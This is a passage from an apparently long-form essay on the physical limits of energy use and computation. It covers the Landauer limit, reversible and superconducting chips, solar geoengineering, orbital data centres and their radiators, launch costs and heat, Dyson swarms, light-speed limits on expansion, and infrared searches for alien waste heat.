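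Conventional circuits would have to stop earlier. They store each bit as a small amount of energy and release that energy as heat when the bit changes. If the energy is too small, random thermal motion will flip the bit. The chance of this at each step is about e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the stored energy. A chip with ten billion gates that switch a billion times a second makes about 3 × 10²⁶ switching steps a year. To limit errors to one a year, E has to be about 61k_BT. This is 88 times the Landauer limit, so conventional circuits lose more than six of the 17 doublings.

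*Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) describes a superconducting design that keeps bits well protected but recovers most of their energy before erasing them, so a low error rate no longer requires releasing much heat. Herr estimates that all the devices on such a chip would together release about seven times the Landauer limit.

Heat also limits how tightly engineers can pack computers. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator must shed as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers produce. According to a reader's comment on *The Kelvin Limit*, Zhirnov and colleagues calculated in 2003 that switches packed as densely as possible would release 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre. That is roughly a thousand times what the same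 area of the Sun's surface radiates.

### Better software

Software has improved much faster than hardware. The IEA finds that better programs and chips have together cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year recently. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

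We can't use the Landauer limit to predict how long this will continue. It sets the least heat released by erasing a bit, but nobody knows how few bits a computer has to erase to translate a page or design a drug. Gains of tenfold a year can't last for long, though, because ten years of them would cut the energy each task needs by a factor of ten billion.

So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold that year, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in comparable tasks. The IEA reports that the main AI companies had three times as many active users as a year earlier. New uses probably explain much of the remaining growth, since making video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. This resembles a rebound of more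 than 100%, although better models would have attracted many of these users even without the efficiency gains.

### How much computing a heat budget allows

If a society limited how much direct heating it would accept, it would also limit how much ordinary computing it could do at a given efficiency. The next table compares the B200's efficiency with the Landauer limit, again assuming that each operation erases a thousand bits. In the last two rows, 20 terawatts go to everything else people do.

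| Heat budget | Power for computing | Operations per second, B200 | Operations per second, Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's data centres | 55 GW | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Today's total energy use | 20.8 TW | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 K of heating, with feedbacks | 600 TW | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10³² |
| 3 K of heating, with feedbacks | 1,860 TW | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10³² |

With 600 terawatts, each of ten billion people could have 60 chips like the B200 running day and night. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* notes that a human brain uses only about 20 watts. Computers as efficient as brains could therefore do as much thinking as 30 trillion brains on the same power.

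Data centres' power use could double 13 times from today's level before reaching the 1 K limit. Better chips could double computation another 17 times without releasing more heat. Computation could therefore double 30 times in all, with more of that growth coming from efficiency than from added power.

The heat limit becomes more urgent once efficiency stops improving. Suppose that each year data centres use 15% more power and chips become 27% more efficient, so that computation grows by 46%. After 50 years, the chips reach the Landauer limit and data centres use about 60 terawatts. From then on, power use must also grow by 46% a year for computation to keep growing at that rate. Data centres would then reach the 1 K limit in about six years, instead of the 17 it would take if their power use kept growing by 15%. Growth in computation would more likely slow down, but this would be a sudden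 change for people used to computation doubling every two years.

### How reversible computing avoids the limit

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must release heat.

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two inputs pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Passing the outputs through the gate again restores the original inputs. DeBenedictis notes in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) that there is no fundamental lower limit on the heat such a gate releases.

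A long calculation with these gates leaves behind many intermediate results, and erasing them would release all the heat the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to avoid erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate results have returned to their starting values, leaving only the copy. This roughly doubles the number of steps and needs extra memory.

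In a working circuit, the energy has to go somewhere while a bit changes. An ordinary chip charges each wire suddenly from a fixed voltage V and loses ½CV² of energy as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t and loses only about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance. The rest flows back to a power supply that stores it for the next cycle. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for turning ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, points out that charge can flow back only if the circuit undoes its calculation. Otherwise the circuit loses the full switching energy, far more than the Landauer limit.

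### The costs of running slowly

In an adiabatic circuit, an operation that takes twice as long loses half as much energy. A chip run at half speed therefore uses a quarter of the power, so the same heat budget can support four times as many chips, which together do twice as much computing. Doing ten times as much computing for the same heat would require a hundred times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed.

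*RENESIS* therefore recommends the approach for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. Much of AI fits that description because it consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. At current chip prices, few companies would buy a hundred slow chips to save electricity, but a strict limit on heat could give them a reason to.

Today's transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching. In an illustrative calculation, DeBenedictis assumes that 80% of a chip's power goes into switching. If reversible logic recovered all of that but left the leakage unchanged, the chip would use a fifth as much power. Running it more slowly would then use more energy per operation, because the transistors would leak for longer during each one. Larger gains need colder chips or transistors that leak less.

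Errors set another floor. A reversible computer has to correct them, and the correction produces a record of what went wrong, which the computer eventually has to erase. If each operation fails with a small probability p, the record contains at least

p log₂(1/p) + 1.44p

bits per operation. For one failure in a million, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits, so the heat could in principle be almost 50,000 times below the Landauer limit for one bit. In practice, detecting and fixing errors takes many additional gates, which have their own losses. No one has built a reversible computer large enough to measure this cost.

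### Working hardware

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reversible logic in 1984. Since then, about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, according to DeBenedictis. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product.

The latest reversible chip is Ice River, from the British company Vaire. In a test in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder, which corresponds to the same saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The chip runs at 500 megahertz, and Vaire wants to reach a gigahertz. It is made with a 22-nanometre manufacturing process that leading chipmakers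 left behind years ago.

A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, or about 17 months of progress for ordinary chips at the recent pace. Ice River mainly provides evidence that a complete circuit can recover more energy than the recovery equipment wastes. In eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Hannah Earley of Vaire says the team deliberately kept the logic simple and worked mostly on the resonator, which recycles the energy. Vaire wants its second chip to compete with ordinary designs on performance, power and size.

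DeBenedictis considers the resonator, which supplies the power, the main obstacle to larger reversible chips. A reversible chip needs roughly as much power flowing into it as an ordinary one, but saves energy by sending most of it back. The resonator has to store and return this energy about a billion times a second, and its coils lose some each time. The proposed remedy is a superconducting coil that stores more energy in less space. One layer would be enough for Horse Ridge, a small Intel chip that controls quantum bits and uses at most 165 milliwatts, while converting a B200 would take hundreds of layers.

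Superconducting circuits have come closest to the physical limits. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) cooled a ring of 256 superconducting junctions to about 4 kelvins and sent bits around it as tiny magnetic vortices. Moving a bit past one junction released less heat than the Landauer limit at that temperature, as long as the bits circled the ring at most 1.4 billion times a second. The result doesn't contradict Landauer's principle, because the ring carries out no logic and erases nothing. But every computer needs to move bits, and a reversible computer could stay below the limit only if moving them did not exceed it.

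A second ring, which contained devices intended for reversible logic, released about 16 times the limit in heat. Tolpygo and colleagues think the vortices met unexpected barriers where the two kinds of section joined. With the heat from refrigeration included, each step in this ring still releases at least 16 times the room-temperature limit. This is far below the energy ordinary chips use to switch a bit, but the ring does much less than a processor.

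Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years. None of the test chips comes close to supporting that date. If reversible computers eventually did a thousand times as much work per joule of heat as the best ordinary ones, computation could double ten more times without releasing more heat. At a growth rate of 46% a year, those doublings would take 18 years.

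## Engineering studies of cooling the planet or moving energy use into space

More efficient computers can do more work while producing the same amount of heat. Engineers have also studied two ways to use more energy without overheating the Earth, by dimming the sunlight that reaches it or by moving energy use into space. Dimming would allow energy use to double a few more times, but each doubling would require blocking more sunlight than the last. Far more energy could be used in space, but the orbits that companies now plan to use are so low that much of the heat would still reach the Earth.

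### Trading sunlight for heat

In the energy-balance equation, the sum of absorbed sunlight and waste heat Q sets the surface temperature. To keep the temperature the same, each extra watt of waste heat per square metre therefore requires the Earth to absorb one watt less of sunlight. If a shade blocks a fraction f of the Sun's light, and F is the 238 watts per square metre that the planet now absorbs, then

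f = Q/F

Heat of 42 watts per square metre would cause 12 K of warming, and offsetting it would require blocking 18% of sunlight. This method reaches its limit when all sunlight is blocked and human energy use supplies the full 238 watts per square metre. That is 121,000 terawatts, or 12.5 doublings from today. At 2% annual growth, energy use would reach this limit 88 years after 18% of sunlight had to be blocked.

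Blocking sunlight can offset waste heat only in the global average. A shade cools sunny places most, while people release much of their waste heat in northern cities, at night and in winter. Those cities would therefore be warmer than they are now, and tropical seas would be cooler.

### Aerosols and sunshades

The cheapest way to reflect sunlight is to put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze of fine droplets. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released about 15 million tonnes and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Published cost estimates for delivering sulphur dioxide by aircraft are around $20 billion a year for each degree of cooling.

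Each added tonne of sulphur cools the planet less as the dose rises, because the droplets merge into larger ones that reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. In simulations from 2015, Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology found that cancelling the warming from high greenhouse gas emissions until 2100, which means offsetting a forcing of 5 or 6 watts per square metre, would take as much sulphur every year as five to seven eruptions the size of Pinatubo's.

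If a society accepted 1 K of direct heating, it could release 1.25 watts per square metre, allowing for climate feedbacks. Using aerosols to offset another 4 watts per square metre would raise that limit to 5.25. Energy use could then double 2.1 more times, which would take 73 years at 2% growth.

A shade in space could block more light without adding anything to the air. Roger Angel, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, worked out the best-known design in 2006. About 16 trillion thin discs, each 60 centimetres across and weighing about a gram, would float near the point between the Earth and the Sun where their combined gravity keeps an object in step with the Earth. The discs would weigh 20 million tonnes in total, block 1.8% of the sunlight and last about 50 years. Angel estimated the cost at a few trillion dollars, assuming that electromagnetic guns could launch the discs far more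 cheaply than rockets.

The table scales up Angel's design.

| Warming to offset, without feedbacks | Waste heat (W/m²) | Sunlight blocked | Doublings from today | Mass of shade (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 3.3 | 1.4% | 6.3 | 15 |
| 3 K | 10 | 4.2% | 7.9 | 47 |
| 7 K | 24 | 10% | 9.2 | 110 |
| 12 K | 42 | 18% | 10.0 | 200 |

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket now flying, should carry about 150 tonnes to low orbit once it is fully reusable. Even Angel's original shade would need 133,000 such flights just to reach low orbit, and its final position is much farther away. The shade would also have to grow with energy use. After ten doublings, 2% growth adds 0.84 watts per square metre each year, and offsetting that would take nearly 4 million tonnes of new shade annually, on top of replacements.

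### If the shade or the heat stops

The main worry about aerosols is that people might stop replenishing them. The haze would clear within a year or two, and the warming it had prevented would arrive much faster than ordinary climate change. Losing a shade that offsets 42 watts per square metre would at first warm a layer of sea 50 metres deep by about 6 K a year. People could avoid this warming by cutting their energy use, which would reduce the heat at once, but they would have to shut down most of their energy supply during an emergency.

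It might be worse than a failure of the shade if a war or an economic collapse ended most energy use while the shade stayed in place. The Earth would then have 18% less sunlight and little waste heat to make up for it. The simple formula gives about 14 K of cooling, and spreading ice would reflect still more light. In one well-known climate model, the whole planet freezes when sunlight falls by 6 to 9%. A large sunshade would therefore need a reliable way to open quickly.

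### Solar power and plants in dimmer light

A shade that blocked 18% of sunlight would reduce the output of solar farms by about 18%, so shading suits a society that runs on fusion. If the shade blocked all sunlight, solar, wind and hydroelectric power would all fail, though the heat people released might drive some weather.

Shading the planet would give crops less light, but they would benefit from the cooler weather. In 2018, Jonathan Proctor and colleagues estimated the balance using harvest records from after the Pinatubo eruption and an earlier one, and found that the two effects roughly cancelled. Their estimate was for a thin haze offsetting greenhouse warming. Under a much thicker shade, the loss of light would matter more, especially for plants that already grow in the shade of others.

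A society with 121,000 terawatts could grow its food under lamps. Ten billion people eat about 1 terawatt of food energy. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food and lamps turn 60% of their electricity into light, growing that food takes about 170 terawatts. But lighting forests and ocean plankton as brightly as the Sun does would put back much of the energy that the shade had removed. Plants use only visible light, which carries a little less than half of the Sun's energy. A shade that blocked only infrared could in principle offset about 120 watts per square metre, enough for 11.5 doublings of energy use, without reducing the light that plants use.

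### How large a radiator has to be

The alternative is to use the energy away from the Earth. Like the Earth, a spacecraft can shed heat for long only as infrared light, which it gives off from a surface called a radiator. The power it sheds is

P = 2εσAT⁴

where A is the area of a flat panel, ε is its emissivity (how well it radiates compared with a perfectly black surface), and the 2 counts both sides. At 300 kelvins, a black surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. With an emissivity of 0.9, a panel sheds 827 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt needs 1.2 square kilometres.

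| Radiator temperature | Panel area for 1 GW (km²) |
|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 1.21 |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 0.83 |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 0.65 |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 0.52 |
| 500 K (227 °C) | 0.16 |
| 1,000 K (727 °C) | 0.01 |

Hotter radiators can be smaller, but the chips they cool can't run very hot. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) uses 370 kelvins, based on a claim by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, that AI chips can operate at that temperature. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that modern chips slow down at 83 to 85 °C and that the coolant has to be 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. It puts the practical limit for coolant at 40 to 60 °C, or about 313 to 333 kelvins. A radiator for today's chips therefore needs about 60% more area than one at 370 kelvins, and more still if the coolant is near the lower end of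 that range.

A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but pumping a gigawatt of heat from 320 to 400 kelvins takes at least 0.25 gigawatts of power, which the radiator also has to shed. The radiator's area falls from 0.93 to 0.48 square kilometres, but the extra solar panels take up about 0.6 square kilometres. This makes the satellite larger, which supports Forethought's view that heat pumps are more trouble than they are worth.

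Real radiators also absorb heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, accounts for this heat and finds that a megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square metres of radiating surface and 5,640 square metres of solar panels. A gigawatt would need 2.5 square kilometres of radiating surface and 5.6 square kilometres of panels. Micrometeoroids will puncture radiators this large, so engineers have to divide the cooling loops into sections that can fail separately, which adds weight.

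The radiators are still smaller than the solar panels, so cooling doesn't rule out computing in orbit. Their weight matters more than their size. Those on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, partly because they run at around −40 °C. At that rate, shedding a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of radiators. Forethought expects warmer carbon-fibre radiators to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the total to 5,700 tonnes, but nobody has flown such radiators at this scale.

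*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to do without separate radiators. Its designers would mount the chips on the backs of the solar panels, which would then shed all the heat. A simple balance shows why this could work. A panel facing the Sun absorbs sunlight on one side and radiates from two, so if it absorbs and radiates equally well,

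1,361 = 2σT⁴

and T is 331 kelvins, or 58 °C. This doesn't depend on the panel's efficiency, because the electricity turns into heat in the same place. It is close to the warmest temperature that today's chips allow, with little margin for heat arriving from the Earth.

### Beaming solar power to the ground

Engineers studied orbiting solar power stations long before anyone proposed orbiting data centres. In the late 1970s, NASA and the US Department of Energy designed a satellite with 50 square kilometres of solar panels and a mass of 35,000 to 50,000 tonnes. It would have beamed 5 gigawatts to the ground from geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth.

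The size of the receiver depends on how much the waves spread. A transmitter of diameter D sends waves of length λ over a distance d into a spot about 2.44λd/D across. With a wavelength of 12 centimetres and a transmitter one kilometre wide, the spot is 11 kilometres wide. If the transmitter were near Angel's sunshade, 1.5 million kilometres away, the spot would be about 450 kilometres wide, so a shade that also sent power to Earth would need a much larger transmitter.

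In 2023 a Caltech satellite sent a detectable microwave beam to a rooftop in California. Cheaper launches would help solar power satellites as much as data centres in space, but every joule that reaches the ground still heats the Earth. Supplying 600 terawatts this way would take 120,000 satellites of 5 gigawatts each and bring direct heating to about 1 K. To get past the limit, people have to do the energy-hungry work in space and send back only the results, which suits computing well because its results weigh nothing.

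### Plans and test flights

In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that uses 700 watts. According to The Next Web, the satellite ran Google's Gemma language model the following month and was the first to train a language model in orbit. Starcloud planned a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026. The Atlantic Council reports that Axiom Space launched its first data-centre nodes in January 2026. China's Three-Body constellation has 12 satellites, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

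Companies have proposed much larger systems. SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which the company described as "a first step towards a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) gives SpaceX's goal as 100 gigawatts of new computing capacity a year. It also lists 51,600 proposed satellites from Blue Origin and clusters from Google that could start launching in 2027. Google's published design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of a central point.

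The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that its satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. They would follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the deadlines as one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, gives 2028 as the earliest date for the first satellites.

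The same company has warned investors that its orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to a Reuters report quoted by Gizmodo. An analyst at S&P Global says companies usually launch far fewer satellites than they apply for. In Scientific American, Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham says larger satellites are easier to hit and elaborate cooling systems have more ways to fail.

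If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, about what one AI server rack needs, a million of them would provide 100 gigawatts, less than 0.5% of world energy use. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so if a million were launched every year, the fleet would level off at 500 gigawatts, with new launches only replacing old satellites. Moving that much energy use off the Earth would offset 14 months of growth at 2% a year.

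### Mass and cost

The number of launches needed per gigawatt depends on how much the satellites weigh. Musk assumes 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel's figures for SpaceX's next internet satellite, the Starlink V3, come to 20 kilograms per kilowatt without AI computers. Turyshev adds up the panels, radiators, structure and engines and gets 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

| Estimate | Mass for 1 GW (tonnes) | Starship flights for 1 GW | Flights a year for 100 GW a year |
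|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10,000 | 67 | 6,700 |
| Starlink V3, without AI computers | 20,000 | 130 | 13,000 |
| Turyshev | 34,000 to 59,000 | 230 to 390 | 23,000 to 39,000 |

*SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) reports that US regulators have cleared Starship for about 145 flights a year and that the rocket has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence, but SpaceX itself tells investors that the goal needs thousands of launches a year. Using the masses Turyshev gives, 145 flights would deliver about half a gigawatt.

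Forethought puts the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing on the ground at $37.6 billion, including $25.6 billion for the computers. In orbit, the total would be $48.2 billion if launching costs $250 a kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Launching now costs about $1,500 a kilogram. Reaching $100 would require a Starship whose two stages each fly about ten times, and SpaceX had not yet reused the upper stage when Forethought published its study in May 2026.

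Turyshev assumes that the buildings, power supply and cooling for a kilowatt of computing cost $10,000 to $40,000 on the ground, and that a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt. To compete, the satellite must then cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram to build and launch. Forethought's ground costs, excluding the computers, are $12,000 a kilowatt, which would set the limit at $300 a kilogram for the same mass. If launch cost $100 a kilogram, only $200 a kilogram would be left for building and testing the spacecraft, which reusable rockets don't make cheaper.

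Chips that failed in orbit would also stay broken. About 9% of AI chips fail each year in large data centres on the ground, where technicians replace them. At that rate, a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years, while its panels and radiators still worked.

The links between satellites also limit the kind of computing the satellites can do. Van Berkel compares 8,000 server racks in a building with 8,000 satellites joined by lasers, and counts the connections between the two halves of each network. A cubic formation of satellites has about 400 connections and a flat one about 90. The building has at least 4,000, and several times as many if each rack has several links. Van Berkel concludes that satellites could answer users' requests, which are largely independent of one another, but could not compete at training the largest models.

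Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that orbital computing costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as computing on the ground. The University of Virginia's NSDPI (2026) also expects it to cost more in the near term, but sees military value in it. Forethought, the most optimistic of these sources, expects orbital computing to matter little before 2030 but thinks it could make up much or even most of the new computing capacity in the 2030s. That forecast is credible only if Starship becomes about as reusable as SpaceX's smaller Falcon rockets.

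### The heat that low orbits send back

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* describes computing in space as a "thermal quarantine zone". In the orbits that companies have chosen, the quarantine leaks. From 600 kilometres up, the Earth fills 30% of the sky. A flat panel that faces the Sun above the line between day and night is edge-on to the Earth, and the share of its heat that goes to the Earth is

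(1/π) × [arctan(1/√(H² − 1)) − √(H² − 1)/H²]

where H is the distance from the Earth's centre divided by the Earth's radius. At 600 kilometres H is 1.094, and the share is 25%. Across Starmind's altitudes it runs from 27% down to 19%.

The panel also gives off more heat than the computers use. If it absorbs 90% of the sunlight and converts 30% to electricity, it takes in 3 joules for each joule of electricity, and all three leave as infrared. About 0.75 joules of this goes toward the Earth, and it comes from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet. By the earlier estimate, an average solar farm on the ground adds about 0.6 joules for each joule of electricity. A data centre in low orbit could therefore heat the Earth about as much as one running on a solar farm, but only a quarter as much as one running on nuclear power. The effect on the surface would be somewhat smaller, because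 gases high in the atmosphere would absorb part of the infrared and radiate some of it back to space.

Higher orbits solve the problem because less than 1% of the heat released in geostationary orbit would reach the Earth. But rockets need more fuel to get there, and signals take about a quarter of a second for the round trip.

### Heat and pollution from launches

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* also warns of a "heat debt", because burning rocket fuel heats the Earth. A fully reusable Starship would burn about 4,500 tonnes of oxygen and methane on each flight, including roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases 5 × 10¹³ joules. Only about a tenth of this energy becomes the orbital energy of a 150-tonne payload of satellites, and this too turns into heat in the atmosphere when they fall back.

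At Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the payload supplies 15 megawatts and takes 39 days to use as much energy as the launch released. At Turyshev's highest mass, it takes about 230 days. The launch therefore adds a modest amount of heat, equal to between 2 and 12% of the energy that the satellites use over five years. Making the satellites also releases heat, and if this takes 200 megajoules per kilogram, about as much as new aluminium, the total rises to between 3 and 20%.

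Those percentages also limit growth. If launches and factories released all of the 600 terawatts of heat that causes about 1 K of warming, and none of the satellites' own heat reached the Earth, the satellites could use 5 to 30 times that much power, which is two to five more doublings. To use more power than that, people would have to build the satellites in space from material mined on the Moon or asteroids, or make them last much longer.

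Launches would have other noticeable effects far sooner. According to SpaceWar, SpaceX's board has promised Musk 60.4 million shares if the company deploys 100 terawatts of computing in orbit, nearly five times today's world energy use. Even at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, keeping that much in orbit would take 1.3 million Starship flights a year. Those flights would burn about 1.3 billion tonnes of methane, nearly half of the world's natural gas production.

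Satellites also leave metal in the air when they burn up. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entered each year. Aluminium oxide particles gathered 10 to 30 kilometres up, mostly outside the tropics. They changed temperatures higher in the atmosphere by 1.5 K and weakened the ozone hole in spring. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would eventually bring down at least 100 times as much metal. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, called for a technical review covering such effects in its comments on the SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin applications. The FCC treated environmental harm as outside its jurisdiction and approved Starmind without an environmental review.

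### From the Earth to the whole Sun

Balbi and Lingam list expansion into space as one possible path for a growing technological society, alongside collapse and an end to growth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 18 trillion times the power people now use, but energy use would reach that level after only 44 doublings.

| Source of power | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
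| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13.0 | 460 |
| Sunlight through a disc as wide as geostationary orbit | 7.6 × 10¹⁸ | 18.5 | 650 |
| Sunlight through a disc as wide as the Moon's orbit | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 24.9 | 870 |
| 1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 37.4 | 1,310 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44.1 | 1,540 |

Expanding energy use from the Earth to the entire Solar System multiplies the time available for growth by only three or four. Energy use would grow from 1% to 100% of the Sun's output in 230 years.

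The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. No known material could bear the strain in a solid shell, the form people often picture, and a shell would drift until it hit the star. A Dyson swarm avoids both problems because each collector follows its own orbit. The collectors still have to avoid collisions, and they shade one another more as the swarm becomes denser.

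A complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would cover 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Turyshev puts today's spacecraft solar arrays at 30 to 165 watts per kilogram, which means 2.5 to 14 kilograms per square metre at 30% efficiency. A swarm made of the lightest arrays would have twice the mass of the planet Mercury, and one made of the heaviest would have about two thirds of the mass of the Earth. With films of 100 grams per square metre, the swarm would have less than half the mass of the Moon.

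The builders would also have to lift this material out of a planet's gravity. Taking Mercury apart needs at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. A Type I civilisation, using 10¹⁶ watts, would need almost 6 million years to supply that, while a finished swarm could do it in about 80 minutes. The only practical way is for each batch of collectors to power the mining for the next. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated in 2013 that automated factories working like this could dismantle Mercury in about 31 years. Their schedule depends on factories that can copy themselves, which nobody has built.

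A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would also have to shed heat. Once the swarm is complete, heat radiated inwards only lands on other collectors, so the swarm can lose heat only from its outer side. At the Earth's distance it would settle at 394 kelvins, or 121 °C. To run at 300 kelvins, it would need to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun, with three times the area. Astronomers look for this heat when they search for swarms around other stars.

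A complete Dyson swarm would harm the Earth. If it lay inside the Earth's orbit, the planet would receive as much power as before, but as infrared instead of light. The Earth reflects very little infrared, so it would absorb more heat than it does now, and its plants would get no sunlight. If the swarm lay outside the Earth's orbit, at 300 kelvins, the Earth would still get sunlight but would be surrounded by the warm swarm instead of cold space. Even without a greenhouse effect, sunlight and the swarm's infrared would together keep the Earth at about 333 kelvins, or 60 °C. The builders would have to leave wide gaps in the swarm to keep the Earth habitable.

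### Why the speed of light ends exponential growth

Once energy use exceeded the Sun's output, further growth would require energy from other stars. At 2% growth, energy use would match Kardashev's figure for a whole galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts, in about 2,800 years. But the Milky Way is around 100,000 light-years across, and nothing can travel faster than light, so even a signal sent from Earth today would take some 75,000 years to reach the far side.

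The general rule is simple. If people spread outwards from the Sun at the speed of light c, then after t years they can have reached every star within a sphere of radius ct. The power available is proportional to the sphere's volume:

P ∝ (ct)³

If the available power rises as the cube of time, its growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. The rate falls to 2% a year after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. Travelling more slowly reduces the power available at any given time but does not change the growth rate. Beyond about a thousand light-years, the rate drops to 2/t because the Milky Way is a thin disc and there are no more stars to reach above and below it.

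Energy use could keep growing by 2% a year for a while after growth in the supply drops below that rate, because nearby stars would at first provide more power than people needed. Stars near the Sun give out roughly 0.002 times the Sun's power per cubic light-year. If people were using the Sun's whole output when they began expanding at the speed of light, demand growing by 2% a year would overtake the supply after about 750 years. At a tenth of the speed of light, this would take about 240 years.

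These dates unrealistically assume instant construction around every star, yet 2% growth would still end within about 2,300 years. Growth of 1% would roughly double that time. No advance in engineering would change the outcome, because doubling the volume of a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius means extending it by 260 light-years in every direction.

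## Searches for the waste heat of other civilisations

If a civilisation kept doubling its energy use until it captured much of its star's light, nearly all of that energy would leave as infrared light, whatever the civilisation did with it. Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat in 1960. Astronomers have since checked about 100,000 galaxies and more than 100 million stars and found nothing that clearly needs an artificial explanation.

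### The expected spectrum

Suppose a Dyson swarm absorbs a share α of its star's light and gives off waste heat equal to a share γ of it. If starlight is the only energy source and all of it ends as heat, α equals γ. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* treats the star and the swarm as black surfaces at temperatures T* and T_w. At wavelength λ, the brightness relative to the bare star is then

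1 − α + γ × (T*/T_w)⁴ × B(λ, T_w)/B(λ, T*)

where B is Planck's formula for the light from a black surface. If a swarm at 300 kelvins takes 10% of the light of a star at 4,000 kelvins, the visible light dims by only 10%. But the star looks 22 times brighter than normal at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, and 72 times brighter at 22 micrometres. The same equation works for a galaxy if swarms surround many of its stars.

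The paper also gives a simpler version of the formula for long wavelengths. For a swarm at 255 kelvins that takes 15% of the light, it yields a gain of almost 600. This is too high at 22 micrometres, where the full formula gives about 135.

According to the paper, Dyson swarms would probably run at roughly 150 to 600 kelvins. With starlight at 5,800 kelvins and waste heat at 290, an ideal engine could turn 95% of the energy into work. Cooling the swarm to 29 kelvins would raise this to 99.5%, but the radiators would need 10,000 times the area.

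### How dust imitates waste heat

Dust also absorbs starlight and gives off the energy as infrared. If astronomers ignored the dust in a typical spiral galaxy, its infrared light would suggest that civilisations were using 20% of its starlight. For the dustiest galaxies, where stars are forming rapidly, the figure can reach 40%.

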